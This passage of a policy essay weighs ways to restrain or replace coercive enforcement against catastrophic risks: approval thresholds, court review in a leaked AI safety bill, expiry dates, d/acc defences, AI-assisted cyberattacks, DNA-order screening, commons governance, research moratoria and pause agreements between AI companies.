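Requiring three approvals may not be safe enough, although it looks like a good compromise. In the earlier illustration with a million capable people, the enforcer had to stop 99.8 per cent of attacks, and a majority that fails to act 0.9 per cent of the time would already miss that target. Rivals may also refuse far more often than one time in ten. If each refuses 30 per cent of the time, a majority fails to act in 16 per cent of cases and a unanimous group in 83 per cent, which is closer to the Security Council's experience.

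One way to ease this conflict is to match the number of approvals to the damage a mistake would do. Two approvals might be enough to pause a training run for a week, because a wrongful pause does little harm and ends by itself. Destroying a data centre could require four. This rule works badly against an attack that will succeed within hours and can be stopped only by irreversible force.

### Court approval

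The enforcer can also be required to get a court's consent. If an agency recognises 90 per cent of dangerous cases and a court independently accepts 90 per cent of those, together they stop 81 per cent. If each would also approve enforcement in 10 per cent of harmless cases, together they approve it in only 1 per cent. The court helps less if it sees only the agency's evidence, because it will then tend to repeat the agency's mistakes.

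An argument over such a test began in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

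In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

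The requirement that the risk be imminent could matter even more. A model might have a 1 per cent chance of helping someone kill a million people over the next two years. That is 10,000 expected deaths, far above the threshold of 50, but a judge might reasonably find that the risk was not imminent.

The case for a strict test is that governments also abuse such powers or use them without explanation. The Cato Institute reports that earlier in 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without public explanation, and that the company responded by blocking access for all users. A court hearing would at least have forced officials to give their reasons to a judge. Anthropic has an interest in limiting the government's power to block its products, but that doesn't make the limits wrong.

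Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of its draft bill that overrides state laws. Its head of federal affairs, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), said the draft doesn't include everything the company would like to see in law.

American surveillance law lets the attorney general approve emergency wiretaps immediately, as long as the government applies to the court within seven days. The same rule for AI models would let officials act quickly and still answer to a judge. It wouldn't help with a missile strike, because a later ruling can't undo one.

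### Expiry dates

If a power has an expiry date, its supporters must assemble a majority to renew it, instead of its critics having to assemble one to abolish it.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the law behind the NSA's telephone records programme, had an expiry date from the start, which Congress extended several times. It lapsed on 1 June 2015, after Snowden's leaks, and the next day Congress passed the law that ended bulk collection. The section lapsed again in March 2020, when the two chambers couldn't agree on a renewal, and Congress hasn't revived it since.

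The surveillance court, by contrast, kept renewing the programme's 90-day permissions. It met in secret and usually heard only the government's side. Congress voted in public, after voters had learned from a leak what the law allowed. Expiry dates seem to work when whoever decides on renewal has the information and a reason to refuse, though one programme is weak evidence.

When a surveillance law lapses, the government loses a power, but when the rules on a flexHEG chip lapse, the chip's owner loses the use of the chip. A deadlock between governments would therefore hurt users instead of the enforcer. The permanent minimum of allowed computation is meant to limit that harm.

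### A mandate to protect the right to leave

Under the narrowest mandate, the enforcer would protect people's ability to leave and little else. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described a "framework for utopia" in which people form communities with whatever rules they like, and nobody can force others to join or stay. In a 2014 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined an "Archipelago" where each community has its own island, and a central government keeps communities from attacking each other and protects the right to leave.

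This closely fits the ideal of voluntary interaction, because anyone who dislikes a community's rules can move away. Outsiders can also check the enforcer's work. It is much easier to establish whether a border guard let a family through than whether a laboratory was making a vaccine or a weapon.

People who are allowed to leave a community also need somewhere that will take them and enough money to start again, and children need to know that other ways of life exist. The enforcer must be strong enough to make any community let people leave, by force if necessary, so a narrow mandate limits what it may do more than what it could do. Moving to another community doesn't put anyone beyond the enforcer's reach.

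The idea works least well for dangerous technology. The right to leave an island does not protect people from a pathogen released on another one. To prevent attacks between islands, a central government would need to inspect laboratories before anything dangerous left the island. For biology, at least, its mandate would need an exception allowing nearly all the inspections that supporters hoped to avoid.

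## Designs that need less force

Alexander's island government could inspect laboratories much less if a released pathogen did little damage. Several designs reduce the enforcer's job this way, instead of trying to restrain an enforcer with a huge job.

### Defence that works when many people ignore it

The best-known case for relying on defence is *My techno-optimism* (2023) by Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain. Buterin argues that free societies do best where attack is difficult. He thinks Switzerland can leave much of its power to its cantons partly because mountains protect it. He considers the open Eurasian steppe, which had no such protection, the opposite of a well-governed utopia. These examples are selective, since the Netherlands is free despite being flat and Afghanistan is mountainous but not liberal.

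Buterin calls his programme d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic and "acc" for acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they harm and that need no central authority, such as air filters, fast vaccines, tests for viruses in sewage and secure software. An air filter works the same way regardless of who released a virus or why, so it avoids the problem of telling peaceful uses from harmful ones.

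His sequel, *d/acc* (2025), describes a hypothetical outbreak in 2042. Filters already clean the air in most buildings, and pocket devices beep when they detect the virus. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough to end the outbreak.

The arithmetic is plausible for some diseases. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others and filters halve this to 1.5. If 60 per cent of infected people then pass the virus to nobody, the average falls to 0.6 and the outbreak dies out. This defence would work even if 40 per cent of people ignored the advice, whereas interception has to stop nearly every attack.

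This approach fails against a much more contagious disease. Someone with measles can infect about 15 others in a population where nobody is immune. With the same 60 per cent co-operating, filters would have to prevent more than 83 per cent of infections, rather than half. An engineered virus might also spread before people tested positive.

For pathogens, the important question may be whether people can afford a defence that works, even if the attack is cheaper. The main objection to d/acc is that some attacks may always cost less than the defence against them, which is the first of Jervis's questions about the offence-defence balance. If clean air cost $50 per person a year, an invented figure, the world would pay about $415 billion. That is far more than any terrorist could spend, but only a third of one per cent of world output. The air filters would also work against many different attacks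 and against ordinary flu.

Some weapons favour attack, and Buterin himself puts nuclear weapons among them. He suggests making societies more resilient, because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains. Local food and power supplies could prevent many of those deaths, but they couldn't save the people in the cities that were hit.

*Balance of power* (Buterin, 2025) presents d/acc as an answer to Bostrom's vulnerable world, arguing that if everyone has good defences, people will be less willing to hand power to a protector out of fear. Buterin also wants to spread technology widely, partly through laws and taxes that push companies to share it. These aims can conflict for dual-use technology, because a shared tool for designing vaccines may also give more people dangerous knowledge.

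Buterin takes seriously the criticism that defences could take decades to build while dangerous AI may be only a few years away, so he accepts two measures that rely on law. The first is liability, which would make the users, suppliers or developers of an AI system pay for the harm it does. He would also consider extending it to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, to give them a reason to secure it. The second, which he would support if liability weren't enough, is a way to switch off most industrial AI chips for a year or two. He calls both "temporary stopgaps", because a laptop may be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today.

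### Software security as a test

Software is a useful test of defence because many attackers live in countries that won't arrest them, so defenders have had to work largely without force. AI has also recently made it much easier for both defenders and attackers to find flaws in software.

The number of publicly recorded security flaws passed 100,000 in 2026 (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 18 November 2026). That was more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of flaws, a share that has barely changed (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). In July, VulnCheck's figure for flaws discovered by AI was about 1 per cent (Poireault, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, 2026). One of the firm's researchers concluded that AI was so far helping people find flaws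 more than exploit them.

Even if attackers still exploit only 1.4 per cent of flaws, the number they exploit will double if the number of flaws doubles, to about 1,400 in this case. Google's researchers, who evidently count differently, found 141 exploited flaws among those disclosed from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. At that pace the yearly total would rise by about two thirds. The researchers also think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a security patch. Patches are dual-use because this comparison reveals the flaw, which attackers can then exploit against people who haven't installed the patch.

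Attacks increased later than discoveries did. In September the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen record numbers of patches but no comparable rise in attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, still expected AI to help attackers more than defenders for a while, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. By 24 November the centre had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined cheap AI models with hacking programs originally written to test defences, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

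The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. This is strong evidence that defence can work against attacks that need few resources. But many organisations don't follow good practice, and AI makes neglect more dangerous. If a company keeps 995 of its 1,000 systems secure, and a human intruder has a 2 per cent chance of finding each of the other five, the intruder has about a 10 per cent chance of getting in. A program that searches every system thoroughly will almost certainly find at least one of the five.

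The balance could still change. On 1 December the centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, even though nobody had planted a flaw in it. The centre advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install software fixes within hours.

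If a defence stops nearly all attacks on software, society can usually survive the rest, because companies can restore their data and claim on their insurance. The attacks that get through would do much more harm if they released pathogens or shut down a country's power for months.

### Screening DNA orders

A chokepoint is a scarce input or supplier that a technology's users must rely on. Controlling one lets an enforcer deal with a few companies instead of everyone with dangerous knowledge. For example, most laboratories that need long strands of DNA buy them from a limited group of suppliers.

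Many gene synthesis suppliers compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has said its members, who promise to do this, account for about 80 per cent of the world's capacity. The other 20 per cent is a serious gap. Screening costs money and delays orders, so suppliers that skip it can charge less, and a customer with something to hide has a reason to choose them.

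Screening has also failed tests. With the FBI's knowledge, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The fragments weren't infectious, but the suppliers should have asked questions. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI to redesign known toxins on a computer and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After the developers improved their software, it caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

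Even good screening can fail if suppliers don't tell each other about the orders they refuse. Suppose each supplier catches 95 per cent of dangerous orders, independently of the rest. Someone who tried 20 suppliers would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one order filled. If the first supplier to refuse him warned all the others, his chance would fall to about 5 per cent. But customers expect confidentiality and most unusual orders are innocent, so suppliers have reason not to share this information.

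Most screening of DNA orders has been voluntary. An American framework from 2024 would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, and American senators introduced a bill with a similar aim in early 2026. A rule for suppliers would also need to cover the makers of machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

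Compulsory screening still relies on coercion, because a government would have to fine or close suppliers that refuse. But it would be coercing companies, and a mistake would usually delay an order rather than lead to a raid on a vaccine laboratory. Screening wouldn't stop a government that makes its own DNA, or anyone who gets a pathogen from nature or a laboratory freezer.

### Rules that users enforce themselves

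Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, collected cases in which people had looked after shared resources such as pastures and fisheries for centuries without state control or private ownership. Political scientists had long assumed that users would ruin such resources without one or the other. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who broke it and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for violations.

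In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed eight principles that the lasting arrangements had in common. They fit dangerous biology unevenly.

| Ostrom's principle | How well it fits dangerous biology |
|---|---|
| **Clear limits on who may use the resource** | Poorly, because an outsider can work unseen |
| **Rules that suit local conditions** | Well; laboratories already match precautions to the pathogen |
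| **Users help make the rules** | Only partly, because the public would suffer the harm but doesn't run the laboratories |
| **Monitors who answer to the users** | Well for carelessness, which colleagues can notice; poorly for secret intentions |
| **Graduated sanctions, mild at first** | Well for lapses; not at all for an attack |
| **Cheap ways to settle disputes** | Well |
| **Governments let users organise** | Well in most democracies |
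| **Small groups nested in larger ones** | Well inside a country; poorly between rival states |

The field evidence for the principles is fairly good. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies of shared resources and found that the principles held up well. Gibson, Williams and Ostrom (2005), in *Local Enforcement and Better Forests*, compared 178 groups of forest users and found that forests were in better condition where users regularly monitored the rules. Such comparisons can't rule out that people guard forests more carefully when they are already in good condition. Researchers may also overlook groups that failed and broke up.

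People who manage without the state may still use force. In *The Lobster Gangs of Maine* (1988), the anthropologist James Acheson describes how fishermen defend their territory against outsiders. They may begin by tying a knot round an intruder's buoy as a warning. If he stays, they cut his traps loose, which is illegal and can start a feud.

Graduated sanctions start gently because a first offence may be a mistake. They make no sense for a pathogen attack, but a group can use them for the lapses that come before an accident, such as a broken seal or a skipped inspection.

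American nuclear power companies have done this since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They realised that another accident at any plant could ruin them all, and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. It grades each plant and shares the results with the heads of the other companies, so a poor grade is embarrassing. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credits the institute with large improvements in safety, but argues that it needed the federal regulator's backing. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The company replaced its leaders only after the regulator shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

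That is the best case for shared rules about rare catastrophes, but it depended on conditions that won't always hold. The companies were few and easy to identify, and none of them wanted an accident.

### When scientists stop

Scientists have sometimes agreed to stop dangerous work before any law required it. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers worldwide to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. No one is known to have broken the halt. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules.

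The halt was easy to keep because few laboratories could do the experiments, many of them depended on the same government funding, and everybody expected to start again within months. But a voluntary halt among scientists did nothing about the people who most needed to stop. The Soviet leadership was secretly expanding its germ weapons programme at the time, and the meeting left biological weapons off its agenda.

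Later halts have a mixed record. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers paused experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but waited about a year. In 2015, scientists broadly agreed that it would be irresponsible to create babies with edited genes until the safety questions were settled. In 2018, the scientist He Jiankui did it anyway, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. One person was enough to break the agreement, and other scientists' disapproval came too late to stop him.

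The timing of an agreement to stop may matter more than the number of people who join it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against making "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror cells themselves and then stopped. Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet, so researchers give up relatively little by stopping, and there is no secret stockpile to find. A halt will be harder to maintain once someone has a working method.

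### Making conquest a bad bet

Rivals might also hold back because they have more to gain from peace. In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argued that advanced AI could multiply the world's resources so much that fighting over them would be foolish. He named the idea after Pareto improvements because almost everyone would prefer such a future to the present.

His argument depends on how much people value extra wealth. He assumes each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's welfare, however rich they already are. Suppose two parties each own half of all wealth. After a large increase in the total, each can accept an equal split or try to take it all. Suppose also, for the next table, that a party that tries and fails keeps only what it had at the start.

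| Total resources grow by a factor of | Gain in welfare from an equal split | Gain from taking everything | Chance of failure above which trying doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 0.41 | 1.10 | 63% |
| **10** | 2.30 | 3.00 | 23% |
| **1,000** | 6.91 | 7.60 | 9% |

If growth is 50 per cent, a party has good reason to fight even if it will probably lose. But with a thousandfold increase, a 10 per cent chance of failure is enough to make an equal split better than fighting. A real war could also leave the loser with far less than it had at the start.

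The result depends on the assumption about welfare. A leader who values twice as much wealth twice as highly, perhaps to spread an ideology, would try to take everything unless the chance of failure were above about 50 per cent. People may also want more than their rivals have, which growth cannot give to everyone.

Fear is a more serious problem than greed. Drexler recognises that people object to others' wealth because the wealthy tend to use it at other people's expense, and he wants military systems that can defend but not attack. Without such systems, even very rich states would still have the reasons to strike first that Jervis describes. Buterin says in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if growth keeps speeding up, a small lead can widen until the leader takes over. Sharing the gains works only if each side believes it will still be strong enough to collect its share.

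Drexler thinks governments won't plan for such abundance today because it sounds like science fiction. He therefore suggests that unofficial groups work out agreements in advance, so that leaders can adopt them when events make them reconsider. This takes few resources and no force, but it can't help against somebody who wants to destroy the world's wealth rather than own it.

### Promises between AI companies

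AI companies have already had trouble making promises to hold back. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training more capable models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that critics count this decision against the company, but the company's reasoning is what the prisoner's dilemma predicts.

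A promise to pause if the others do avoids that problem, but it may be illegal. Competition law bans many agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, because these can harm customers, who have no say in them. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made such an agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work needn't wait for an exemption.

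The subscribers have a point even if their case fails, because four companies that agree to slow down might prevent a disaster or might use safety as an excuse to keep prices high. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the competition experts who answered its questions opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what is allowed. A government could also require every developer to pause. That would solve both the legal problem and the problem of rivals carrying on, at least within one country, but the government would have to enforce the pause.

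### Where force is still needed

These approaches work against different harms, and most of them leave something for an enforcer to do.

| Harm | What helps most | What force still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary attacks on software** | Good security practice | Arrest attackers within reach; penalise dangerous neglect |
| **Natural outbreaks and weaker engineered ones** | Clean air, early detection and vaccines | Very little |
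| **Accidents in laboratories and power plants** | Peer inspection and graduated sanctions | Close sites that ignore their peers |
| **A small group planning a pandemic** | Screening, then defence | Make suppliers screen; arrest the plotters |
| **A race between companies** | Joint rules and reliable checks | Make every company comply |
| **A race between states** | Shared gains and defensive weapons | Punish cheating, if anyone can |
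| **A state's secret weapons programme** | Defence, where there is one | Deter its use or stop the programme |

Force is hardest to replace in the fourth and last rows. A small group that wants a pandemic won't respond to shunning or a share of future wealth, and a state can make its own supplies. Police can arrest a small group, but stopping a state may mean war.

Combining these approaches could make the enforcer's job much easier. In the earlier example with a million capable people, the enforcer had to intercept 99.8 per cent of attacks. Suppose that screening stops 90 per cent of attacks and that defences contain 80 per cent of the rest before they become catastrophes. Even without any police work, only 2 per cent of attacks would then cause a catastrophe, so the police would need to stop only about 90 per cent of attacks. They might manage that with informers, tips and warrants, without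 making everyone wear a camera.

These figures are invented and assume that each layer fails independently, but a skilled attacker could look for a pathogen that gets past both the screening and the vaccines. If half of the attacks that beat the screening also beat the defences, 5 per cent would get through, and the police would need to stop about 96 per cent.
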